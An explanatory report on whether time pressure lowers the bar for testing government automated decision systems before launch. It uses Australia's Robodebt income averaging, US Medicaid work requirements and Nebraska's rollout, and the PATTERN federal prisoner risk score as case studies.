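# Does urgency lower the bar for testing automated decision systems before use?

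## What pre-deployment evaluation is and how its bar can be lowered

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or cases, or strongly shapes officials' decisions. Governments use such software to calculate benefits, pick tax returns for checking, sort visa applications and assign prisoners to security levels. Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing and review an organisation does before a system affects real decisions. The evaluation bar is the amount and quality of evidence the organisation requires before using the system.

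Evaluation takes time, and governments often adopt automated decision systems when time is short, such as when parliament has fixed a benefit's start date, claims are arriving faster than staff can read them, or an epidemic has closed offices. If a system launched in these conditions goes wrong, haste may not be the cause, because agencies also launch badly tested systems when they are under no time pressure. Isolating the effect of urgency therefore takes some care.

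### Which systems count

An automated decision system can be simple. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, covers everything from a program that calculates a payment using a formula in legislation to machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past data. A system still counts as automated if a human is involved. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) distinguishes six roles for the software, ranging from summarising information and setting out options for an official to reaching a decision and carrying it out with nobody involved.

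*Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes a task force that New York City convened in 2018, whose members spent several months unable to agree on what counted as an automated decision system. One question was whether an Excel spreadsheet could qualify.

Duties to test depend on how an automated decision system is defined. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, but the definition of AI excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. Canadian departments must apply the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* to rule-based systems too, though the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated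 Decision-Making* says they may leave out software that merely applies a plain statutory criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The broad definition is more useful here because the American one would exclude a scheme like Robodebt, in which the Australian government raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, using arithmetic and no machine learning.

### What a full evaluation covers

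Evaluation starts with legality, because an accurate decision is still unlawful if the agency had no power to automate it. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), which guides the drafting of Australian legislation, a system that itself makes an administrative decision needs express legislative authority. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to link each business rule in the software to the section of the Act it comes from, so that a reviewer can compare the two.

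Testers next check the data and the accuracy of the results. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a testing framework for UK government bodies in which teams count missing and faulty records, check whether the data represent the people the system will be used on, and then score the software on cases that its builders held back. For a prediction model, testers can also use a harder check called external validation, which tests the model on people or places other than those its builders used. A good average can hide a bad result for some people, so testers also compare errors by group. In one of Boban's illustrations, the system misses 5% of the relevant cases in one group and 9% in another. If a gap like that remains at the end, someone has to sign off on it and give reasons.

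Software testing checks whether the program does what its authors intended, including in borderline cases. Suppose a benefit goes to people with income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000. Boban would have testers try an applicant who meets both conditions, applicants who fail one or both, and an applicant with an income of exactly £20,000. Testers must also check the connections to other systems. Two agencies may both have a database field labelled "income" but define it differently, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends settling such definitions early. In user testing, staff and members of the public then try out the screens. A badly worded question can steer people towards one answer, and if that answer is wrong, a correct rule will produce a wrong decision.

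*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) argues that agencies must stress-test the last item, a route of appeal, on real examples before launch. An agency could easily treat it as paperwork and leave it until later. The paper also calls for every decision to be reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same output when somebody challenges the result months afterwards. The agency must therefore keep the version of the software that made the decision.

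Few systems need all of this in full. Canada's directive has four impact levels, from decisions with brief, reversible effects to those with irreversible ones. A Level I system needs no peer review or special approval, while a Level III system needs approval from the department's deputy head and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board. An organisation lowers the bar when it accepts less evidence than it would otherwise have required for the same system with the same stakes, so a light test of a low-stakes system is not a sign of a lowered bar.

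### Five ways the bar can fall

The simplest way to lower the bar is to shorten the evaluation. A trial planned for twelve weeks might run for three, with the same tests but about a quarter of the cases. However, the bar depends on the evidence gathered rather than the time taken. An agency that replays 10,000 closed cases through the software overnight may learn more than it would from a three-month trial in one office. Agencies can also use shadow running, which means running a system on real cases without letting its output affect anyone. Doing this in ten offices gathers cases ten times as fast as doing it in one. Some evidence can't be gathered faster, such as seasonal patterns in claims or the outcomes of appeals that take six months to hear.

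An organisation can also run the whole test but lower the pass mark. For example, a team that required 90% accuracy might measure 84%, and someone then decides that 84% is enough. Boban puts target-setting at the start of a project, before anyone has a result to defend. A target of 84% may be sensible if caseworkers get 80% of cases right, provided the team argued for it before seeing the score. Stopping a test early can also be sound if the team wrote down beforehand what result would justify stopping.

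Narrowing the test is harder to spot, because the results on the remaining parts may be excellent. The testers leave out a region, a minority group, the link to the payments system or the appeal process. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists among the failures the National Office for Identity Data, which had outsourced an algorithm for judging passport photographs and could not independently verify that it judged them correctly. Dropping a test that would have revealed nothing does not lower the bar. Boban accepts that a simple rule-based system may not need elaborate attempts to trick it. The doubtful cases are those in between, where a team with no time for a test persuades itself that the test was redundant.

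Sometimes the evaluation is thorough but the launched system differs from the tested one. Engineers make a late fix, connect a new source of data, or extend the system to people who were not in the trial. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to test again after every modification. The Government of Canada asks departments to treat a system as new if they change the client population or use it for a different service, but not if they install a security patch or move it to another server. A team with automated tests can rerun all of them in a few hours after each change, without testing any less thoroughly.

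Finally, an organisation can lower the bar by postponing checks until after launch when it could have made them before. Monitoring after launch is still good practice, and some faults appear only in live use. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* proposed that departments complete peer review before a system goes into production, and the directive now requires this.

Pilots complicate this last category. A pilot is a limited trial on real cases, meant to inform a decision on wider use. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible. In Canada, a pilot counts as production, and the directive applies, if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. The same trial may therefore count as testing under the US rules but as live use under the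 Canadian ones. The Canadian reading is surely closer to the truth for the people in the trial, although the difference would narrow if, as Landau and colleagues propose, nobody in it ended up worse off than under the old system. A staged rollout, in which the organisation launches to a few cases and adds more only if results are good, raises the same difficulty and protects people only if someone is prepared to stop it.

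### What a short test can miss

When a test produces no errors, the rule of three can be used to estimate how high the error rate might still be. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates this rule for surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

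Let p be the true error rate. If the cases are independent, the chance that all n come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Even if a system makes no errors in 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be 1%. A system with that rate would get through 300 cases without an error about one time in twenty. If the agency then used it for 24,000 decisions, about 240 would be wrong.

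| Test cases, all correct | Error rate still possible (95% confidence) | Errors in 24,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 720 |
| 300 | 1% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 72 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 24 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true number of errors may be zero. But the limit on the error rate is much higher for a small group than for everyone. If 60 of the 300 test cases come from one minority, then under the rule, the error rate within that group could be as high as 5%. If that group also accounts for a fifth of the 24,000 decisions, all 240 errors could fall on its 4,800 members.

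The rule also requires the n trials to be independent, according to *A Look at the Rule of Three*, and 300 cases from one office in one week seldom are. If every applicant in the sample is a salaried employee, the test gives no information about the self-employed, however many such cases the testers add. A case also counts as "clean" only if someone knew the right answer and compared the system's answer with it. If the system applies fixed rules, a few well-chosen cases can test it better than a large random sample, because an applicant on exactly £20,000, for example, might not appear in 300 ordinary files. But those chosen cases don't show how often the incoming data are wrong.

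Errors on this scale matter more when they happen quickly, because an agency may have made most of the 240 before the first complaint arrives. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation.

### Four kinds of urgency

Deployment is urgent when each week without a useful system does a lot of harm or loses a large benefit, or when decision-makers believe it does.

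With a fixed deadline, such as a start date in a statute or a budget, delay does little harm until the date and a great deal after it. A backlog does harm continuously, as people wait for money or a decision. In an emergency, events have overwhelmed or halted the ordinary procedure, and losses mount within days. In competition, an organisation fears that a rival will launch first. Government agencies rarely face this pressure, but frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) do. A project can involve more than one kind of urgency, as when an epidemic produces a backlog of claims.

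From outside, cost-cutting can look much like urgency. Levy and colleagues note that American local governments face shrinking transfers and legal limits on their own revenue, so they are drawn to software that promises more service for less money. An agency in that position may skimp on testing even without a deadline. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether six more months on the same budget would have restored the missing tests. If only more money would have restored them, urgency was not the cause. The distinction blurs when a finance ministry has already budgeted for savings starting in a certain month, because the agency then has a deadline as well.

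Testing can also be neglected without either pressure. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, and for more than half of the systems they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations. In some cases this was because nobody had set goals in advance, so there was no pass mark to lower. Many of the 433 were experiments or internal tools, so the figures are evidence of weak habits more than of harm to the public. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) reports an Australian case that did affect the public, an investigation into automatic cancellations of income support made without considering the job seeker's circumstances. According to the subtitle, the system had not been updated after the law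 changed.

### What would show that urgency lowered the bar

A list of rushed systems that failed cannot establish whether urgency lowers the bar for testing. Journalists and auditors look into failures, so rushed systems that worked get overlooked, as do many systems that failed without being rushed. In a 2022 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of nine algorithms fell short of basic requirements. One of the six helped decide which businesses received Covid-19 support, and its shortcomings included weak IT controls. The court also found weak IT controls at the bodies handling housing benefit and state pensions, so the weakness in the Covid-19 system may not have been caused by the emergency. The auditors examined systems already in operation, so their findings don't establish how much testing preceded each launch.

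Showing whether urgency lowers the bar requires comparing how the same agency tests systems with and without time pressure. Ideally, the agency would have launched two similar systems, one against a deadline and one at its own pace, and recorded for each how many cases it tested, what pass mark it set, which groups and components it covered, whether it launched the version it had tested, and which checks it left until later. Comparing an agency with itself holds its staff, budget and habits roughly constant, but urgent projects may also be larger or more novel than routine ones.

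Where no such pair exists, the history of a single project can help. If managers shortened a test plan after ministers set a deadline, that is good evidence that urgency lowered the bar, and the evidence is stronger if the tests were restored when the deadline moved. Formal waivers, which give permission to skip a required test or safeguard, can record the reason. The OMB memorandum requires officials to justify each waiver and publish a summary. But an agency can lower its bar without a waiver, and a bad outcome doesn't show that it did, because well-tested systems sometimes fail and badly tested ones sometimes work.

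## Benefit systems launched to a budget or statutory date

Budgets and laws often fix the launch date of a benefit system before anyone knows whether it works, because governments usually record a change in who gets paid as a saving from a particular month. Australia's debt-raising scheme, Robodebt, began as a 2015–16 budget measure. In the United States, a July 2025 law requires most states to check, from 1 January 2027, whether many adults on Medicaid (joint state and federal health insurance for people on low incomes) are working or studying. Both governments expected large savings, so a late start would cost the treasury money but leave nobody waiting for a benefit, which matters when estimating the effects of delay.

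### How income averaging created false debts

Australian income support depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight, and recipients declared those earnings to the Department of Human Services. The tax office held a cruder figure, the total that each employer had paid a person over the year or part of it. Robodebt used both, according to the overview chapter of the Royal Commission that investigated it, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Software picked out people whose declared earnings differed from the tax figure, and the department wrote telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or agreed that the total was right, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Where the average was more than a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department treated the difference as an overpayment and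 demanded the money back, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

Suppose a café worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. She earns nothing while on benefit, declares this, and correctly receives $500 each fortnight. Her employer reports $13,000 to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as the period.

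| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $300 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $200 |

The thirteen alleged overpayments of $200 total $2,600, and the penalty raises the demand to $2,860, although she owes nothing. For someone who earned nothing while on benefit, the false debt is b × t × (Y/26 − f), where b is the number of fortnights on benefit, t is the rate at which benefit falls as income rises, Y is the year's pay and f is the amount a person may earn each fortnight before benefit falls. The formula does not take into account when she worked, so her accurate declarations could not protect her.

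Averaging can also understate a debt. Under the same rules, someone who is on benefit all year, earns $300 every second fortnight and hides that income owes $1,300. Averaging spreads the pay to $150 a fortnight, which reduces the calculated debt to $650. The method works for people with steady pay. Human Services had rarely used it before, and usually with the recipient's agreement.

The department could have found the problem without a pilot. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small differences as well as large ones, so it doesn't show how much money was wrong. Even so, fewer than one debt in twenty matched, a rate that would probably fail any accuracy test.

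### The budget timetable and the missing legal advice

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and asking employers for detailed pay records when necessary. The budget proposal included 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. According to the overview in the Tasmanian Times, the government expected gross savings of $1.1 billion from these reviews and $1.7 billion over five years from the whole package. It could reach these figures only by taking officers out of most cases.

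The idea for robodebt came from a branch of Human Services that was under pressure to do more compliance work. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director there, expressed reservations in 2014 about proposing it without testing. Late that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy and legislation, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015, a colleague advised strongly against the whole proposal.

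Human Services responded by changing the wording. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a draft of 23 January no longer mentioned averaging or the need for legislation. Social Services got the need for legislation put back into the version that went to ministers on 12 February, which the Minister for Social Services signed on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had prepared a budget proposal that said no legislation was required and that income would be assessed in the same way as before.

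A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March, less than five weeks after the minister's signature. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). With that many proposals to read, ministers were unlikely to notice a missing word, and the document gave them no reason to ask about averaging.

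### What the pilot covered

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that Human Services began a pilot in April 2015. Officers ran the cases manually, but they already relied on the tax figure to raise a debt when someone did not reply to a letter. The pilot could show how people responded to the letters, but not whether the online forms or the automated process worked, because the department had not yet launched them.

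Only about 40% of people in the pilot made contact. Some of the reviews went back five years, and former recipients had moved house or stopped checking their government accounts. At 20,000 letters a week, the rate the department reached in September 2016, a 40% response would leave about 12,000 people a week open to a debt based on averaging alone. This was the scheme's main practical weakness, but nobody properly evaluated the pilot's results before the full launch.

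The online version started with a limited release in July 2016, the last part of which involved around 1,000 people. The department then went straight to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it had once reviewed in a year. The overview in the Tasmanian Times lists several faults that were still unresolved. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some wages twice because it failed to match employers' names. Nobody had tried the screens on recipients, because the department planned to do user testing in 2017.

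User testing might have exposed a misleading omission in the form. The letter told people to confirm their employer and total earnings, and many did because the annual total was correct. The form did not warn them that the department would then spread that total over the whole period, including fortnights when they had no work.

By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those in the online scheme. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000, presumably because it includes people who had not repaid anything.

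### What haste explains and what it does not

The Royal Commission attributed some of the online system's difficulties to haste. With more time, the department would probably have fixed the deleted income, the duplicated wages and the misleading screens. It had already accepted that it should test the screens but launched the system before doing so, which is fairly good evidence that it lowered its bar for testing.

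Averaging itself is harder to blame on haste. Human Services knew in 2014 that the method usually gave the wrong figure, and it had the legal objection in writing before the minister signed anything. Some other harmful features were deliberate. For example, staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Officials would have learned little from six more months of testing.

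The budget date may still have made the warnings easier to ignore. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Royal Commission concluded that a perceived need to "just get it done" meant concerns about the immature proposal were not raised or not heard. But the timetable did not oblige officials to hide the need for legislation, since the February paper had disclosed it and the minister had signed. A lawful version would have meant changing the basis for people's benefits years after they had received them. The Royal Commission thought Parliament and the public would have opposed that, so dropping the word "averaging" helped the government avoid a political fight as well as a delay.

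The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It judged the admissible evidence against the two officials too weak for a criminal case, and found that the other four people referred to it had not acted corruptly.

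The effects of the launch deadline and budget pressure are easier to separate after launch, because from 2017 there was no start date to meet. The department paused the online system that January to deal with operating problems, and resumed after the Ombudsman reported in April that it complied with the law. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and officials neither finalised it nor acted on it. The government didn't stop raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised against it and when a court case was about to settle. The launch deadline therefore looks like a minor cause, but budget pressure may still have been one, because the government wanted the savings throughout. A case study for the Parliament of Australia likewise traced the problems to failures in the design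 and selection of the policy.

### Medicaid work requirements: eighteen months on paper

The American case is closer to a pure shortage of time, because the law clearly requires states to check whether people are working, and the difficulty is building systems that do it accurately. States had about eighteen months between the law and the start date, and for much of that period they did not know exactly what to build.

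| Date | Event | Time left before 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Law passed | About 18 months |
| 8 December 2025 | First federal guidance | Nearly 13 months |
| 3 June 2026 | Federal rule published | 7 months |
| August 2026 | Federal checklist of key system functions | 4 to 5 months |
| 29 October 2026 | Court strikes out part of the rule | 9 weeks |
| 13 November 2026 | Federal agency lets states defer removals | 7 weeks |

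*Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) is a rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. People aged 19 to 64 who are subject to it must do 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or combine these. They can also qualify on income, and HIVMA's *Medicaid work requirements* (2026), a guide for HIV clinics, puts the threshold at $580 a month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage. The rule excludes some people, including those caring for young children and those who are "medically frail".

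A state's system must try to settle each case before asking the person for anything. According to NASDDDS's *CMCS Issues CIB Summarizing Community Engagement Statutory Requirements*, the state first searches the data it can already reach, such as payroll records, Medicaid claims, and records of college enrolment, job training or community service. It may ask for documents only if these records don't show that someone meets the requirement or is exempt. It must then send an understandable notice, match the reply to the right file and decide. A test of the payroll link alone would miss a fault in any later step and reveal little about self-employed people, who may not appear in payroll data at all.

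A late rule change can waste testing, as with the medical frailty exemption. CMS's June rule exempted people with serious conditions only if the condition significantly impaired them. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 29 October a federal court set aside the impairment requirement nationwide. HIVMA warns that some states may still apply the stricter standard because they had been preparing for it. If a state had carefully tested its frailty check in September, it would have shown that the software correctly applied a requirement the court later set aside. The ruling can be appealed, so the standard could change again.

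NAMD (2026), the association of state Medicaid directors, sent CMS its comments on the rule on 31 July, the day the rule took effect. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that some states told the administration they would not be ready in time. Joan Alker, a researcher at Georgetown University, said there was "simply no way for states to do this right". But an executive at Conduent, a contractor that helps several states run Medicaid, said that many states were prepared and that the vulnerable ones had decades-old computer systems or lacked up-to-date plans.

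Arkansas had already run a Medicaid work requirement for nine months from 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage, nearly a quarter of those subject to it. Most of them had failed to submit paperwork correctly in time, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. The 2025 law also tightened the work rules for SNAP, the federal grocery benefit. Between June 2025 and August 2026, participation fell by 14% nationally and by about 50% in Arizona, where officials attributed the drop to the state's own difficulties implementing the new rules. The national fall is weaker evidence of such problems, because forecasters expected the stricter rules to reduce participation anyway, though not so quickly.

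### The six-month grace period

On 13 November 2026 CMS offered states a "hold harmless" period through 30 June 2027. A state that takes it must still assess whether each applicant or enrollee meets the requirement, but will not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it. CMS also urged states to test the whole process together, from data matching to notices and decisions, and to check how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information. The advice is sound, but it came seven weeks before the start date.

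The arrangement is much like shadow running, since the state withholds the system's most harmful output. It may even give better evidence than an ordinary launch. When a state removes people for not returning a form, it often loses touch with them and never learns whether they were working. During the grace period they stay enrolled, so the state can phone a sample of those it would have removed and find out how many were eligible.

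But the system's other outputs still reach people. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* points out that enrollees will still have to answer questions and deal with notices. States probably can't rewrite those notices in time, so many people will read that they could lose coverage when for the moment they can't, and some may not apply or renew. The Center campaigns for repeal of the requirement, but the timetable causes the problem with the notices whatever one thinks of the policy. The grace period is therefore shadow running only for the decision to remove someone, while the questions and letters go live as they would in an ordinary launch.

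The results may also be misleading. People who know they face no consequences yet have less reason to send in documents, so a state could see more missing paperwork before July than after. States will not face penalties for errors related to the requirement while the hold harmless provision is in effect, which might make them more willing to look for mistakes or less careful to avoid them. The check happens when a person applies or comes up for renewal, so people whose first check falls after June will have no trial run before it has consequences.

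States have until 11 December to tell CMS whether they will use the extra time, and in late November it was still unclear which would. On 20 November, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) listed Connecticut and California among the four. By 24 November, about a dozen states had said they would use the extra time, according to ABC News. Iowa, which was due to start on 1 December, told reporters it would not.

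CMS also had a stronger option. The law lets it exempt a state that is making a good-faith effort, which could postpone the requirement there until as late as 31 December 2028, according to NACo's *CMS issues new guidance on Medicaid Community Engagement Requirements*. An exemption would also have spared people the letters, but it would have produced no data from real cases.

### Nebraska's first months

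Nebraska chose to start on 1 May 2026, eight months before it had to and a month before the federal rule appeared. News From The States reported that when the rule came out, the state health department had to review it to see what it would need to change. According to KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska*, officials had earlier been unable to say how many people their data could clear automatically, because they were still running models to find out. Nebraska partly phased in the change, applying the requirement to new applicants immediately but to existing members only at renewal, and exempting renewals due in May and June.

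ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026) reports early figures. Among people subject to the requirement whose renewals fell in July and August, more than nine in ten qualified. The state refused to renew 533 people. Of these, 43 lost coverage because they did not meet the requirement, and most of the others had not shown that they were working or exempt. Nebraska Appleseed's *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements* reports that the state also rejected 557 new applications through August because applicants had not proved compliance.

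Early results in Nebraska are so far much better than critics feared. Families USA's *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* cites estimates that 28,000 to 41,000 Nebraskans would lose coverage. At the early pace, the state would refuse about 3,200 renewals and 1,700 applications in a year. The comparison is rough because the first renewals may not be typical, checks will become twice-yearly in 2027, and nobody can count the people whom the rules deterred from applying.

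The figures are much weaker evidence of system error, meaning the refusal of someone who was in fact working, studying or exempt. Of the 533 people, 43 were found not to meet the requirement and 490 lost coverage for other reasons. The number of errors among the 490 could be anywhere from 0, if all of them were ineligible, to 490, if all of them were, for example, working for an employer whose records the state could not see. Some of the 43 findings could also be mistakes. The system may also have passed people who should have failed, so "nine in ten qualified" does not mean that it was 90% accurate.

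The average also combines people whom the automatic check cleared with those it could not. Nebraska's Medicaid director estimated that data could settle 74% of cases, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. If this held in July and August, about 26 people in every 100 had to supply information themselves. Fewer than 10 in every 100 failed to qualify, but if nearly all of them were among those 26, over a third of the people who had to respond could have failed.

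A small follow-up would give a better estimate of how many of the 490 were eligible. If the state traced a random 100 of them and found that 40 had been eligible all along, the share for the whole group would probably be between about 31% and 49%, or roughly 150 to 240 people. The state could have done much the same before May by running the check on existing members and phoning a sample of those the check failed to clear.

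### Why one date held and the other moved

In Australia the warnings came from inside the government, and officials removed them from the papers that went to Cabinet. The American warnings were public. The states had to build the systems and would take much of the blame for failures, and many were already suing CMS over the rule. Democrats, who want to roll back the requirement, also won both chambers of Congress the week before CMS announced the grace period, and two senior Democrats asked for a delay that same week. CMS said it was responding to what states had told it about getting the system right. That may be true, but the timing makes it impossible to attribute the grace period to the test evidence alone.

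Even then, the American date moved only in part. States must still begin assessing people on 1 January, with software they finished in a hurry and letters they wrote for a harsher policy. An earlier decision would have let them correct the letters first. Robodebt's schedule allowed more time. Seventeen months passed between the start of the pilot and the full online launch, but the department did not use them to evaluate the pilot's results.

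The two cases therefore need different remedies. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that each new budget proposal state whether it requires a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that question go to Cabinet with the proposal. Those measures would have helped against the concealment of legal advice in Robodebt, but they would not help an American state waiting for the federal rule. Such a state needs a start date counted from the day the rules are settled, with more time if a court or regulator changes them.

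The grace period also allows a comparison that wasn't possible with Robodebt. If states that take the extra six months run end-to-end tests they had planned to skip, that would be good evidence that the January date had lowered the bar for testing. Iowa and any other states that decline could serve as the comparison group, though they may have declined because their systems were already closer to ready. To account for that difference, each state would need to record what it had tested, and the results, before deciding in December.

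## Prison, voting and contract tools built to an ordered deadline

The deadline for Medicaid work requirements was for starting a policy, and American states had to build software to carry it out. Other deadlines are for the software itself, or for a task so large that officials turn to software to finish it. A 2018 law gave the US Justice Department 210 days to produce a risk score for federal prisoners. In 2025, after presidential orders, one agency had 30 days to rebuild a citizenship check and another had 30 days to review tens of thousands of contracts.

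### A risk score for prisoners in 210 days

The First Step Act, which became law on 21 December 2018, lets federal prisoners earn time credits towards early release by taking courses and treatment. Prisoners at lower risk of reoffending can earn credits faster, so everyone needed a risk score, and a late score would have kept some people in prison longer. The scoring tool is called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). According to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), a partial government shutdown significantly cut the time available to develop it. The Institute, the Justice Department's research agency, hired three developers in April 2019, at most 109 days before the deadline. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG released update on the new Risk and Needs Assessment System* (2020)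 gives the tool's release date as 19 July 2019, the last day the law allowed.

The developers used the records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between the 2009 and 2015 financial years, including whether each was arrested or returned to federal custody within three years. They built separate scores for men and women, each with one version for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending. They used boosted regression, a machine-learning method, to choose the items and their weights from data on people released up to 2013, then converted the weights into whole numbers of points. They tested the scores on the 73,701 people released in 2014 and 2015. The general score for men did well for a prison risk score. A randomly chosen man who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen man who did not about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

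The department revised the points after a public consultation, and the second version, 1.2, came into use in January 2020. One example is a 45-year-old man serving a sentence for a non-violent offence, with a clean disciplinary record and three criminal history points, a measure taken from federal sentencing rules.

| Item | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 41 to 50 | 14 | 8 |
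| Three criminal history points | 8 | 4 |
| Finished non-residential drug treatment | −3 | −1 |
| High school diploma | −4 | −2 |
| Two other courses completed | −4 | −2 |
| One vocational course completed | −1 | −1 |
| All other items | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |

His overall risk level is the higher of the two results. A violent score of 6 is just inside the minimum level. The minimum level for the general score should stop at 8, so he belongs in the next level up, "low". But the forms that prison staff used put everyone below 11 in the minimum level, so he would have counted as minimum risk.

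### Errors in the code and on the forms

The wrong boundary was one of four mistakes on the forms. Another doubled the points for criminal history on the women's violent score. Two outside researchers found the mistakes in the autumn of 2020, soon after the Institute hired them for the yearly review that the Act requires.

They also found mistakes in the code behind the weights. It counted people who had taken part in a course as having completed it, and treated each day of work in the prison factories as a separate work programme. It measured age and eleven other items on the day of release, but staff must score prisoners on the day of the assessment, which may be years earlier. When the researchers corrected the code, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

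The National Institute of Justice applied the old and corrected weights to the 130,669 people in federal prison on 28 November 2020, and about 11% changed risk level. The corrected weights moved 2,893 people down from medium risk to low and 2,585 up from low to medium or high, so the errors had helped nearly as many people as they had harmed. Prisoners who stay below medium risk can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of courses, while those at medium or high risk earn 10. Over 360 days of courses, that makes 180 days of credit against 120. The Institute thought that few people had lost credits by the end of 2020, because the pandemic had disrupted the courses.

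A year later, the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported a bigger problem. Staff had been filling in the forms by hand, and for more than 20% of prisoners, or over 26,000 people, the risk level they recorded differed from the one a computer calculated. The database held only the final level, so tracing the mistakes meant going back to paper files. In a trial before launch, comparing just 100 hand-scored forms with the computer's results would probably have revealed about 20 mismatches.

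The 210-day limit explains only part of this. It left the developers little time to have anyone else check their code, but the July release was not yet being used to decide anyone's credits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces Enhancements to the Risk Assessment System* (2020) gives 15 January 2020 as the legal deadline for each prisoner's first assessment. The department therefore had six months when a second team could have rerun the code and a few prisons could have tried the forms. It spent those months on consultation and redesign, which did not fix the coding mistakes.

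### Emergency use for home confinement

On 26 March 2020 the Attorney General, William Barr, told the prisons to send some vulnerable prisoners home to serve their sentences, because Covid-19 was spreading inside. His memorandum, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), listed factors including age, health and conduct. Prisoners with a PATTERN risk level above minimum would get no priority.

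The prisons had been using version 1.2 of PATTERN for about two months. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights pointed out in its *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020) that the tool had not been designed for choosing prisoners to send home. PATTERN estimates the chance of rearrest within three years of release. Prisoners sent home would still be serving their sentences, with location monitoring, so the developers' test on 73,701 released people was weak evidence about how they would behave. The new use also depended most on the lowest boundary between risk categories, whereas the boundary between low and medium mattered more for time credits.

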